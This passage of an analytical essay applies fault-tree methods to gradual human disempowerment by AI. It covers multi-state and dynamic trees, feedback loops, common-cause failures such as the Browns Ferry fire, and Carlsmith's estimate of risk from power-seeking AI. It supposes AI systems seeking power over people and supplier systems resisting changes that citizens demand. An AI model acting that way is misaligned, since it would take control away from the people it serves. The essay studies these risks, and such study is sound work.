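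The reply defeats the objection in logic but is less convincing in practice, because a correct event in a fault tree can still lead analysts to the wrong remedy. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots kept pressing, and the remedy was to change the software. A fault tree could correctly include "Pilot brakes too hard", but an analyst who read that entry might train the pilots or buy stronger pedals instead.

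Normal behaviour is also hard to justify preventing. A path set made of faults such as corroded contacts lists things worth preventing anyway. If the basic events are instead "firms buy cheaper services" and "voters prefer faster ones", preventing them would mean stopping people from doing what markets and elections are meant to let them do. An analyst would do better to pair each normal action with a missing control under an AND gate. For example, "employers automate" could be paired with "no rule keeps enough people able to do the work".

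STPA is a good way to find such missing controls. The scenario in which nobody is left to carry out the voters' order could go into the tree beneath "votes, lawsuits and protests would have no effect". The scenario in which citizens don't know that AI systems decide whom to search doesn't belong there, because the top event covers only cases in which people try.

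## Can logic gates represent degree, time and feedback?

The inputs to an AND gate or an OR gate are either true or false. The gate ignores the order in which they came true, and its output cannot feed back into its own inputs. A gradual loss of influence fits these rules poorly, because people lose influence by degrees and over decades, and each loss can bring on the next. Engineers have had similar problems with machines and have extended fault trees to handle them. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) surveys more than 150 papers and calls the resulting variety of methods a "wild jungle".

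### Partial failure

One system in the survey has two cooling pumps, each of which can work normally, run slowly or stop. The cooling fails if either pump stops or if both run slowly. A multi-state fault tree, which allows a component more than two states, can represent this.

An analyst could treat channels of influence like the pumps. Suppose that the economy and the state can each be open, weakened or closed, and that people can no longer redirect their society if either channel closes or both weaken. Write $E_c$ and $S_c$ for "closed", and $E_w$ and $S_w$ for "at least weakened". The top event is then

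$$T = E_c + S_c + E_w S_w$$

A tree that recorded only closed channels would omit the last term, in which both channels are still open but work badly. That case is probably more realistic for a gradual process.

The formula still uses ordinary gates, but it has more events, and these make the vagueness of the top event worse. An analyst who couldn't define when influence is lost must now also define when it becomes weak. The tree also grows quickly. Six basic events have 64 combinations if each has two states, 729 if each has three, and 15,625 if each has five.

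Most fuzzy fault trees still treat a failure as something that either happens or doesn't. They apply fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, to the failure's probability. In one example from Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey, experts rate a failure probability as low, medium or high, and 0.3 belongs to "low" to the degree 0.5, meaning that half the experts would call it low. The survey mentions one exception, a method by Ren and Kong in which both components and gates can be in a degraded state.

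An analyst could instead apply fuzzy logic to the events. Under its usual rules, an AND gate takes the lowest degree of truth among its inputs and an OR gate takes the highest. If each event in the six-event tree were true to the degree 0.5, both gates would give 0.5, so the choice of upper gate, which mattered so much for the probabilities, would make no difference. But the AND rule ignores how losses add up, which is most of what "gradual" means here. With AND gates throughout, a society that has half lost all six forms of influence scores 0.5, and so does one that has completely lost five and half lost the sixth.

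### Order

The PRIORITY AND gate, whose inputs must occur in a set order, is the oldest way to put time into a fault tree. Vesely and colleagues say analysts don't usually need it in practice, but analysts of social failures may need it more often. If votes lose their effect while employers still need workers, a general strike might restore it, but that option is gone if employers have already stopped needing workers. An ordinary AND gate can't distinguish between the two orders.

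Dynamic fault trees, which Dugan and colleagues introduced in 1992, add further gates for systems like this. One gate makes several other components fail when a trigger fails. Another represents a component with spares that take over one after the other. Each spare has a dormancy factor between 0 and 1 that reduces its failure rate while it is idle. Ruijters and Stoelinga compare an idle spare to a spare tyre, which wears more slowly than a tyre in use.

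Human skills kept in reserve may instead deteriorate because they are idle. A police officer who hasn't run an investigation for ten years is a worse replacement for an AI system than one who stopped last month, and a union that never strikes may forget how to organise a strike. Modelling this would require a dormancy factor greater than 1, which the standard definition doesn't allow.

Dugan and colleagues analysed their trees by converting them into Markov chains, models that move at random among a set of states. Each state records which components have failed and, where necessary, in what order. If the order always matters, three events need 16 states and six need 1,957. Six events would need 64 states if the order didn't matter.

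The PRIORITY AND gate can also behave oddly, because making its later input more likely to fail can make the output less likely. In the strike example, more fragile votes would make the disaster less probable, because votes would more often fail while strikes still worked. Ruijters and Stoelinga say that results like this often indicate a modelling error or a poor design. Here the gate is an indirect way of representing recovery. Losing votes early is less dangerous because people can still get them back, and the tree should show that directly.

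### Repair

Vesely and colleagues consider it harmless to treat every system as unrepairable while drawing the tree, because the difference between a fault that has occurred and one that still exists matters only when calculating probabilities. Repairable fault trees show this difference in the diagram. Some have "repair boxes", which start repairs on the components beneath a gate only after that gate has failed. The analyst can also specify a repair policy, such as a limit on how many components mechanics can work on at once.

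The people who lose a right are also the ones who would have to restore it, through whichever channels still work, whereas mechanics at a power station still have their tools when a pump breaks.

A Markov chain can include this. Suppose there are two channels, each of which fails at a rate $\lambda$ per year. While one is closed, people use the other to restore it at a rate $\mu$. Once both are closed, nothing is left to repair them with, and the loss is permanent. The average time until that happens is

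$$\frac{3}{2\lambda} + \frac{\mu}{2\lambda^2}$$

If each channel fails on average once in 50 years and repairs take 5 years on average, it takes an average of 325 years until both channels are closed at the same time. This falls to 100 years if repairs take 50 years on average, and to 75 years without repairs. The numbers are invented, but they show that a society could become much less safe just by getting slower at repairs, even if each channel stayed as reliable as before. An ordinary fault tree would not show this change.

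### Circular logic

Now suppose that the two channels can bring each other down. The economic channel fails if $a$ occurs or the state channel fails. The state channel fails if $b$ occurs or the economic channel fails. In symbols,

$$E = a + S, \qquad S = b + E$$

If neither $a$ nor $b$ occurs, the equations reduce to $E = S$ and $S = E$. These hold if neither channel fails, and also if both fail. The logic gives no way to choose between the two solutions, which is why fault trees are defined to exclude loops.

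Nuclear risk analysts often face this problem. The pumps in a power station's water system need electricity, and the electrical system needs cooling water. *Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013) describes a model in which analysts had to create or change about seventy links between support systems to break every loop.

The conventional remedy is to ignore one dependency in each loop, preferably one that hardly affects the result. In *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making* (PSA stands for probabilistic safety assessment), Yang, Han and Jin tested this remedy on a simplified nuclear plant in which four support systems formed five loops. In one correct minimal cut set, damage to the reactor core required a disturbance in the plant, the loss of emergency power, the failure of a backup water supply and the failure of the compressed-air system.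 When they broke the loops in the conventional way, the compressed-air failure disappeared from the list, as though the other three events were enough. The calculation also overstated the importance of the backup water supply and understated that of the electrical hardware. They warn that a missing cut set could lead staff to take a system out of service in the belief that nothing else depended on it, though they don't claim that the conventional method always goes wrong.

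They also describe an exact method. The analyst first assumes that no support system depends on another, then restores the dependencies and recalculates until the equations stop changing. For the two channels, the first step gives $E = a$ and $S = b$. The second gives $E = a + b$ and $S = b + a$, and further steps change nothing. A channel therefore fails only if $a$ or $b$ occurs.

Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, reaches the same answer with a shortcut, writing "false" wherever an event appears among its own causes. He argues that this gives the only correct answer as long as every basic event is permanent and the tree contains only AND and OR gates. If basic events can be repaired, the same final state can have two correct answers, depending on what happened earlier. Suppose $a$ occurs and closes the economic channel, which in turn closes the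 state channel. If someone then removes $a$, each channel stays closed because the other is closed. A society where $a$ never occurred also has no active cause of failure, but both its channels are open, so people there still have influence.

This case matters most for gradual disempowerment. A recession or a few years of emergency rule could close one channel for a while, and the two channels could then keep each other closed after the recession or emergency had ended. A tree that follows Porotsky's rule would show no failure as soon as the original cause had gone. The six-event tree also misses this case, because its upper OR gate covers failures that spread from one channel to the others but not failures that outlast their cause.

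Dates remove the circularity. Each channel now depends on what happened the year before:

$$E_{t+1} = a_t + S_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = b_t + E_t$$

No event is among its own causes any more, because this year's economy depends on last year's state. The analyst can start with both channels open and work forwards:

| Year | If $a$ occurs in year 1 only | If $a$ occurs in years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both open | Both open |
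| 2 | Economy closed | Economy closed |
| 3 | State closed | Both closed |
| 4 | Economy closed | Both closed |
| 5 | State closed | Both closed |

A two-year emergency closes both channels for good. After a one-year emergency, the failure alternates between them forever. This is an artefact of the model, since real institutions don't recover the moment their problem goes away. Dynamic Bayesian networks, which appear in Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey, do the same calculation with probabilities and can let a component's condition depend partly on its own condition one time step earlier. Shorter steps make the result more accurate but take far more computing time.

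But having a separate event for each year makes the tree very hard to read. Six basic events over 50 years become 300, and a minimal cut set becomes a list of events with dates. A government can't do much with the information that $a$ must not occur in both 2031 and 2032 when the same is true of every other pair of consecutive years.

### Two channels that support each other

A small model, invented here for illustration, combines degree, time and feedback. The economic and state channels have strengths $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Each year, a channel gains strength if the other is above 0.5 and loses strength if the other is below it:

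$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,(y_t - 0.5), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.2\,(x_t - 0.5)$$

Neither strength can go above 1 or below 0. If both start at 0.6, both rise and reach 1 in year 9. Now suppose that a shock, such as rapid automation, cuts $x$ to 0.35 and leaves $y$ at 0.6:

| Year | Economy, $x$ | State, $y$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.570 | 0.940 |
| 4 | 0.397 | 0.499 | 0.896 |
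| 10 | 0.332 | 0.359 | 0.690 |
| 16 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two equations shows that the sum's distance from 1 grows by 20 per cent a year, whether the sum starts above or below 1. The gap between the two channels shrinks by 20 per cent a year. The outcome therefore depends on whether the sum exceeds 1. A shock that cut $x$ only to 0.45 would leave a sum of 1.05, and both channels would recover.

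Each candidate for the fault tree's event has a problem here. "Both channels reach 0" is clear, but it happens 17 years after the shock, much too late to do anything. "The economic channel falls below 0.5" happens at the right time, but it also happens when $x$ falls to 0.45 and recovers. The shock itself also has a date, but whether it is fatal depends on the strength of the state.

The best candidate is "the sum falls below 1". It is either true or false, and it marks the point of no return unless something outside the model intervenes. But it isn't a failure of either channel. Nobody in this society would notice it, and the economic channel gets stronger for the next four years because the state still supports it.

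This event is also hard to break down into causes. With one threshold per channel, an AND gate on "$x$ is below 0.5" and "$y$ is below 0.5" misses the fatal shock, since $y$ is 0.6. An OR gate catches it but also counts the harmless shock as fatal. A multi-state tree can do better by combining several pairs of thresholds, such as "$x$ is below 0.4 and $y$ is below 0.6". Nine such pairs, at steps of 0.1, cover nine-tenths of the fatal combinations. They still miss the fatal combination where $x$ is 0.35 and $y$ is 0.6, because $y$ is not below 0.6.

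Failure on demand works better, but only if the size of the attempt is stated. Suppose people can make one effort that adds 0.1 to the strength of either channel. In year 3 the sum is about 0.914, so the effort lifts it above 1 and both channels recover. In year 4 the sum is about 0.896, so the same effort fails. With an effort of 0.2, people could wait until year 7. The event "people would fail if they tried" therefore has a definite date in this model, but that date depends on how hard they try, and the effort required grows by 20 per cent a year. People who judged their situation by the economic channel alone would miss the deadline for the smaller effort while things seemed to be improving.

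A simulation represents degree, time and feedback more easily than a fault tree does, but only because its model includes the strength of the feedback and the location of the tipping point, neither of which anyone has measured for a real society.

### Where is the resistance?

The model contains only reinforcing feedback. This is Jedlička's main complaint about gradual scenarios, both Kasirzadeh's and the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks that leaving out protest and open conflict treats people as onlookers and makes the scenarios less plausible.

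Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection from AI. He adds that the workers AI threatens are now often highly skilled and may be better at organising. He expects people whose living depends on the AI industry to form a bloc to defend it, and people who have lost work or autonomy to form another against it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect AI's development.

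A fault tree can include resistance as a safeguard. Under the "No Miracles" rule, an AND gate joins "AI displaces people" to "resistance fails". The analyst can then use an OR gate to join the ways resistance might fail: people might not notice what they are losing, might not manage to organise, or might lose to a government with automated police. Each of these failures suggests a different precaution.

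This works if resistance either succeeds or fails once. It doesn't work if the decline provokes resistance, the resistance stops the decline, and people then go home. Let $D$ be the decline and $R$ the resistance. Suppose there is constant pressure to automate, so that the decline happens whenever nobody resists, and that people resist whenever there is a decline:

$$D = R', \qquad R = D$$

Together these give $D = D'$, so the decline happens exactly when it doesn't. Unlike the loop between the two channels, which had two solutions, this loop has none. If the events are dated, the contradiction becomes a cycle in which people alternately resist and relax. Ordinary societies may do something like this, but a tree without dates cannot represent it.

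Resistance can also backfire. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. "People revolt" would then help to prevent the top event in one part of the tree and help to cause it in another. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention a similar case in engineering, a system that explodes if its safety valve fails while the pump is working, but not if the pump has failed too. Trees like this need a NOT gate, and Porotsky's proof that a loop has only one solution does not apply to them.

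Jedlička makes a good case that resistance is likely, but not that it would be strong enough. Suppose that resistance in the two-channel model strengthens any channel below 0.5 in proportion to its shortfall. If people recover 10 per cent of the shortfall each year, both channels still reach 0 after the shock to 0.35, but in year 38 instead of year 17. If they recover 30 per cent a year, the sum is back above 1 by year 2 and both channels eventually recover fully. So two societies could both have protests and strikes every year, and only one of them would keep its influence. Jedlička leaves it to future research to work out when each social mechanism is decisive.

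Jedlička's examples don't settle the question either. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. Jedlička also allows that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, according to the model, a much larger effort might be necessary.

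Jedlička's point about differences between countries may be harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of influence that is global and permanent, whereas Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. He thinks Europe's labour protections might soften the shock there. A fault tree for a global loss would then join the countries with an AND gate, since people would have to lose their influence in all of them. The gate would offer much less protection if countries that restricted AI fell behind and had to copy those that didn't, because one country's failure would then help to cause the next.

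## What do common causes do to the tree?

Under the upper AND gate, the six basic events of the disempowerment tree have a one-in-a-million chance of all occurring if each has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent. Engineers have learned to distrust figures that assume independence. A common cause brings about several basic events at once, so safeguards that look separate in a diagram can all fail together.

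Stamatelatos and colleagues define common cause failures as two or more component failures that happen at the same time, or within a relatively short interval, because of a shared cause. For example, a crew might install several valves backwards, or moisture might damage several pumps. In their numerical example, three redundant components each have a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 1 in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures come from a cause that affects all three, the probability is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times as high.

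### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole in a wall after running new cables through it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), they held a candle to a temporary seal to check for air leaks, and the seal caught fire. They fought the fire on their side of the wall while the draught spread it on the other side. Nobody realised this until it had damaged many of the cables that controlled two reactors.

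Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems and most of the other's. The plant had two redundant sets of safety equipment, but the second set gave little protection because one fire could reach the cables of both. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits serving both sets failed.

A later study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a less obvious connection. Lights in the control room showed which equipment had power, and the designers believed resistors isolated these lights from the safety circuits. When the insulation burned away, current flowed backwards from the lights and held circuit breakers open, which cut off power to safety equipment. Staff restored some circuits by disconnecting the lights. An analyst drawing a fault tree of the cooling system would have had little reason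 to include the lights.

Neither reactor core melted, because the staff improvised with pumps that were not part of the emergency system. A fault tree containing only the official safeguards would have greatly understated the chance of losing them all, and would have shown a meltdown as certain once they were lost. In 1980 the NRC required plants to keep the cables of safety equipment away from those of its backups, or to wrap one set in fire-resistant material.

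### The beta-factor model

Engineers can include common causes in the arithmetic without knowing what they are. In the beta-factor model, a fixed share of each component's failures, written $\beta$, comes from a cause that disables every component in the group. The remaining failures are independent. If each of three components fails with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) \approx \beta q + \big[(1-\beta)\,q\big]^3$$

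Suppose the economy, the state and culture each fail as a channel of influence with a probability of 0.1. If they fail independently, all three fail with a probability of 0.001. If a fifth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three, that shared cause has a probability of 0.02 and each channel fails by itself with a probability of 0.08. The probability that all three fail is then 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205. This is about 20 times as high as with independent failures, and the shared cause accounts for more than 97 per cent of it.

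Under an OR gate, where one failed channel is enough, shared failures have the opposite effect. They make the top event less likely, because failures that would have happened separately now coincide:

| Share of failures from a common cause | AND: all three channels fail | OR: at least one fails | OR result divided by AND result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 271 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.26 | 45 |
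| 0.2 | 0.0205 | 0.24 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The dispute over the upper gate matters less if the channels share causes. Two people who disagree about whether the state could rescue the economy will reach similar probabilities if they agree that the same cause would bring down both.

Common causes also change which improvements are worth making. If a fifth of failures are shared, halving each channel's own failures lowers the probability that all three fail by only about 2 per cent, and adding a fourth channel with the same weakness helps about as much. Halving the probability of the shared cause lowers the probability that all the channels fail by almost half.

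The value of one fifth for $\beta$ is invented, however. Engineers estimate $\beta$ from records of how often similar components have failed together, and nobody has such records for channels of human influence. Even for nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found that uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate common cause failures. The model also covers only shared causes that disable the whole group. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention more elaborate models for causes that affect only some of the components, but those models need more data.

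The "relatively short interval" in the definition is also hard to apply. For pumps, it might be a few hours. For channels of influence, the interval that matters is the time people need to reopen a closed channel. A cause that took 20 years to close all three channels could still count as a common cause if reopening one took longer than that.

### One event under three names

Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that common causes depend on things outside the fault tree, so an analyst can't find them by studying the tree alone. Experts have to look through the cut sets for events that might share a cause, and Ruijters and Stoelinga call this kind of analysis quite informal. But sometimes a common cause is already in the tree under several names. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of an AND gate whose two inputs are really the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The gate's probability is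 then also 0.1, but an analyst who treats the inputs as independent gets 0.01.

The disempowerment tree may contain this mistake. Three of its six basic events state that the economy, the state and culture no longer need people. Perhaps these are one event, "AI does almost everything people do, better and more cheaply". Call it $i$. With an OR gate at the top, the expression becomes

$$T = i\,E_x + i\,S_x + i\,C_x = i\,(E_x + S_x + C_x)$$

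and its negation is

$$T' = i' + E_x'\,S_x'\,C_x'$$

In the original tree, preventing the top event required preventing at least three basic events, but now preventing the common cause $i$ is enough. If every event has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the top event falls from 57.8 to 43.8 per cent. If the top gate is an AND gate instead, the probability rises from 1.6 to 6.3 per cent, because four events have to coincide instead of six.

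Merging the three events probably goes too far, because a state could still need human soldiers after companies had stopped needing human accountants. The events are likely to be partly dependent, which is the kind of case the beta factor describes.

### Competitive pressure

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why organisations would replace people, and most apply in many industries. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to rivals that let AI systems decide. Companies that employ people must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions, while AI systems face few equivalent rules or costs. Kulveit and colleagues write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

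A better basic event than competition, which has existed for centuries without making people unnecessary, would be the new one: AI becomes the cheaper and better option. Competition is the condition under which this event leads to replacement, so an analyst could write it beside an INHIBIT gate in each channel.

Competitive pressure differs somewhat between channels. A company risks bankruptcy, a government risks defeat by a rival's army, and a newspaper risks losing its readers. A law requiring human oversight in every company in a country would remove the disadvantage of keeping that oversight for companies that compete only with one another, but it would not reduce the threat from a rival's army. Treating competitive pressure as a single common cause therefore makes it look both more dangerous and easier to remove than it is.

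One part of Kulveit and colleagues' account does work as a basic event. They expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. This could happen before AI can do the work, and even if they turn out to be wrong about AI. Surveys and enrolment figures could detect the event "young people stop training for work they expect AI to do", which would leave companies, ministries and newspapers short of people at about the same time.

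### Dependence on the same few AI systems

The closest parallel to the cables at Browns Ferry would be a society whose companies, ministries and news media all ran on AI systems from two or three suppliers. If a supplier's system had a hidden flaw, or if its owners used it to serve themselves, people could lose influence through all three channels at once. An analyst could list "The main suppliers' systems resist changes that citizens demand" as a basic event beneath every channel, using the same name each time so that nobody counts it as three separate failures. This event resembles the barriers that appear in several rows of the 2026 bow-tie preprint.

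The argument by Kulveit and colleagues works just as well with hundreds of competing AI suppliers, so it would be a mistake to treat this cause, dependence on a few suppliers, as a necessary condition.

The nuclear remedy was separation, and a government could similarly require its courts, police and tax office to buy from different suppliers. This would help if the danger came from one company's owners, but it would help less if every supplier trained its systems in similar ways and they had the same flaw. More suppliers would probably also mean more competition, so this remedy could make the previous common cause worse.

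### Losing the capacity to respond

The blog post *Disempowerment spirals* describes a more general common cause: a threat weakens a person or group's ability to respond to it, which lets the threat weaken them further. The post gives the example of criminals who take over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, with each success making the next one easier. Similarly, HIV weakens the immune system, and cults separate members from friends who might help them leave.

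The post distinguishes three capacities: reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do about it), implementation (doing it), and coordination (acting together as a group). In most of the post's examples, the threat weakens these capacities for dealing with other problems as well as with the threat itself. HIV, for example, usually kills people through infections that a healthy immune system would have controlled.

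This broad weakening would make a spiral a common cause. But not all three losses of capacity belong at the bottom of the tree. Losing implementation capacity is practically the top event, since people who can't carry out their decisions can't redirect their society. Losing reasoning capacity might stop people from even trying to, which the top event doesn't cover.

Loss of the ability to coordinate is the best candidate for a common cause. Strikes, boycotts, elections and protests all depend on large numbers of people acting together, so losing large-scale coordination would end explicit influence through every channel. Implicit influence would remain, because someone who buys coffee and goes to work influences the economy without coordinating with anybody. The loss of coordination is therefore a basic event only while society still needs people. In a society that needed nobody's work or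 spending, it would be almost the same as the top event, and listing it as a cause would explain very little.

Write $k$ for the loss of coordination, and let the six original symbols now stand for failures that the two common causes don't explain. With AND gates throughout, the tree becomes

$$T = (i + E_i\,S_i\,C_i)\,(k + E_x\,S_x\,C_x)$$

The shortest minimal cut set now contains only $i$ (AI takes over people's roles) and $k$ (people can't organise a response), so the six apparent safeguards amount to two. If each of the six forms of influence still fails with a probability of 0.1, and a fifth of the failures in each bracket are shared, the top event has a probability of about 0.0205², or 0.04 per cent. This is small, but over 400 times the original one in a million. If a single cause lay behind both $i$ and $k$, and so behind a fifth of the failures of all six forms, the probability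 would be about 2 per cent.

*Disempowerment spirals* presents no data on how often such spirals happen, and acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most existential risks involve them. Most of its examples are cases in which the threat succeeded, but many threats make people better at responding. An invasion can unite a divided country, and a scandal can lead to stronger laws. More usefully, the post suggests that analysts ask how a society could lose its ability to respond to threats in general, instead of listing the threats. This approach is close to the disempowerment tree's and avoids some of the difficulty of an incomplete list.

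### Carlsmith's six premises

Common causes also help to explain a long-running dispute about how to estimate the risk from AI. In a report that he made public as a draft in April 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems which seek power over people will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the catastrophe down into six premises and gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

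| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
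| This grows until nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He called the result his "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the draft. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

In a fault tree, the six premises would be the inputs to one AND gate, and critics object to multiplying their probabilities. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for getting a very low estimate by dividing an event into many stages. In his main example, from August 2015, Nate Silver divided the Republican presidential primary into six stages, gave Donald Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, and concluded that Trump had about a 2 per cent chance of the nomination, but Trump won it. The calculation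 is the same for the disempowerment tree with six events at 0.5 and only AND gates.

The objection is partly about common causes. If Trump survived the first three stages, he was probably more popular than Silver had thought, which would also help him in the remaining stages. His chance in the fourth stage should then have been well above 50 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the three channels. The first fails with a probability of 0.1. If a fifth of failures are shared, the second fails with a probability of about 0.27 given that the first has failed, and the third with a probability of about 0.78 given that both others have. Multiplying these three figures gives about 0.02, as before. Someone who forgot to update would use 0.1 for all three channels and get 0.001.

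Yudkowsky also complained that people hesitate to give a stage a probability close to 1, which can greatly lower the joint probability. If six stages should each get 99 per cent, their joint probability is 94 per cent, but at 90 per cent each it falls to 53 per cent. His other complaint was that people list stages as necessary when the event could happen another way.

Nate Soares, another researcher on AI risk, applied this last complaint to Carlsmith's report. He thought it more natural to see the catastrophe as something many failures could cause. On that view, safety requires many things to go right. If there are six of them, each with a probability of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 98.4 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent. An analyst can therefore make either outcome look unlikely by choosing which one to divide into stages.

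### In defence of multiplying

Carlsmith's defenders can reply that his probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them is valid even if the premises share causes. Critics who think a conditional probability is too low can correct that figure in the table. Someone who raises both 40 per cent figures to 80 per cent gets about 21 per cent overall, and can then argue about those two premises instead of the total.

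Estimating an event's probability as a whole also introduces bias. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, although it can't be. A vivid account of an AI takeover can seem probable until somebody lists everything it requires. Trump's victory also doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen.

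These are good replies to the claim that multiplying is a fallacy. They do less to answer Soares, because correcting the six numbers can't add a route that the premises exclude. Carlsmith's upward revision doesn't settle the matter either, since it might mean that the original figures were too low or that AI had advanced faster than he expected in the intervening year.

### From power-seeking AI to gradual disempowerment

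Carlsmith's first two premises apply almost unchanged to gradual disempowerment, which also requires capable AI and strong reasons to use it. The next two do not, because obedient AI systems could displace people too. His fourth premise is fairly easy to check because it requires more than $1 trillion of damage, but a slow loss of influence might never cause damage that anyone could add up.

The last premise becomes much more doubtful. Carlsmith could give it 95 per cent because he had in mind humanity losing its power to misaligned AI. Many people would give a lower figure for a comfortable society that had let its influence lapse.

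Without the middle two premises, and with the other figures left unchanged for illustration, the estimate is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.49, multiplied by the probability that the use of AI grows into disempowerment. If that probability is 10 per cent, the result is about 5 per cent, and if it is 40 per cent, about 20 per cent. Almost the whole dispute about gradual disempowerment is now about that one probability. To learn anything, an analyst has to break it into parts again and decide again whether to combine them with AND or OR.

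Using conditional probabilities matters even more for a diffuse outcome than for the one Carlsmith analyzes. His premises come in a rough order, which reminds people to assume the earlier ones when they estimate the later ones. The economy, the state and culture have no such order, so an analyst can easily estimate the risk of losing influence in each as though the other two were still as they are today.

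An end date works less well for a gradual loss of influence than for a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, which either will or won't have happened by 2070. A society could lose influence every year until 2070 without yet reaching the top event, and the estimate would count that as a success.

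## How well do people find causes with fault trees and with pre-mortems?

Each side in the dispute over Carlsmith's estimate accuses the other of a mistake in judgement, either dividing an outcome into too many stages or trusting a vivid story. Psychologists have studied mistakes like these since the 1970s, sometimes with fault trees, and have run a smaller number of experiments on pre-mortems. Hardly any of these studies checked whether people found the causes that later turned out to matter, which would be the ideal test. Most measured how likely people thought a cause was, how many reasons they listed, or how confident they felt about a plan.

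### The car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested what happens when a tree leaves out major causes. Their top event was "a car fails to start". The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 imagined failures belonged under each branch.

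Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Cars still fail for those reasons, so these participants should have moved the missing cases to the catch-all branch. They moved very few:

| Branches removed | Catch-all share people gave | Share if they had moved all the missing cases | Share if they had forgotten the missing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | – | – |
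| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |

People who saw the full tree put a total of 39 per cent of cases under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. For people who saw the tree without those branches, the catch-all share should have been 39 points higher, but it was only about 6 points higher. Most of that increase could come from arithmetic alone. Someone who had completely forgotten about ignition systems would still have to scale up the remaining shares to total 100, which would raise the catch-all share from 7.8 to 12.8 per cent. Only the other 1.2 points of the increase suggest any awareness that something was missing.

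Experienced mechanics did better, but they still raised the catch-all share only about half as much as they should have. They obviously knew that ignition systems fail, but they didn't use enough of that knowledge when judging a box labelled "all other problems".

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, made little difference. But when they presented one branch as two separate branches, people judged it to be more important. An analyst could therefore make a cause look more serious by splitting its branch in two.

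The "correct" shares in this experiment come from other participants, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on how the tree is drawn, but it doesn't show how wrong they were about cars. For a machine with good failure records, an analyst can take most of the probabilities from the records and use judgement only for what they omit. Every probability in the disempowerment tree, and any added to ASI-PATH's catch-all boxes, would be the kind of judgement that went wrong in this experiment.

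### Why do people overlook the missing branches?

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three explanations. The first is availability. People judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and nothing reminds them of the causes on a missing branch. The second is ambiguity. Someone who sees no branch for the ignition might put a bad spark plug under "other engine problems", which would move those cases to a named branch instead of the catch-all. Hirt and Castellan had made a similar argument in 1988. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, so not much can be left over.

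To distinguish these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could generate on their own. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is availability, people should list more causes before they estimate anything. If it is ambiguity, the analyst should define the branches better. If it is credibility, the participants were making a fairly sensible inference, and the analyst should tell them that the tree may be incomplete.

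The availability explanation has reasonable support. *An availability bias in professional judgment* (Dubé-Rioux and Russo, 1988) reported the same underestimation among managers in the hospitality industry. If people overlook causes that don't come to mind, those who know more about a subject should do better. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that they were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

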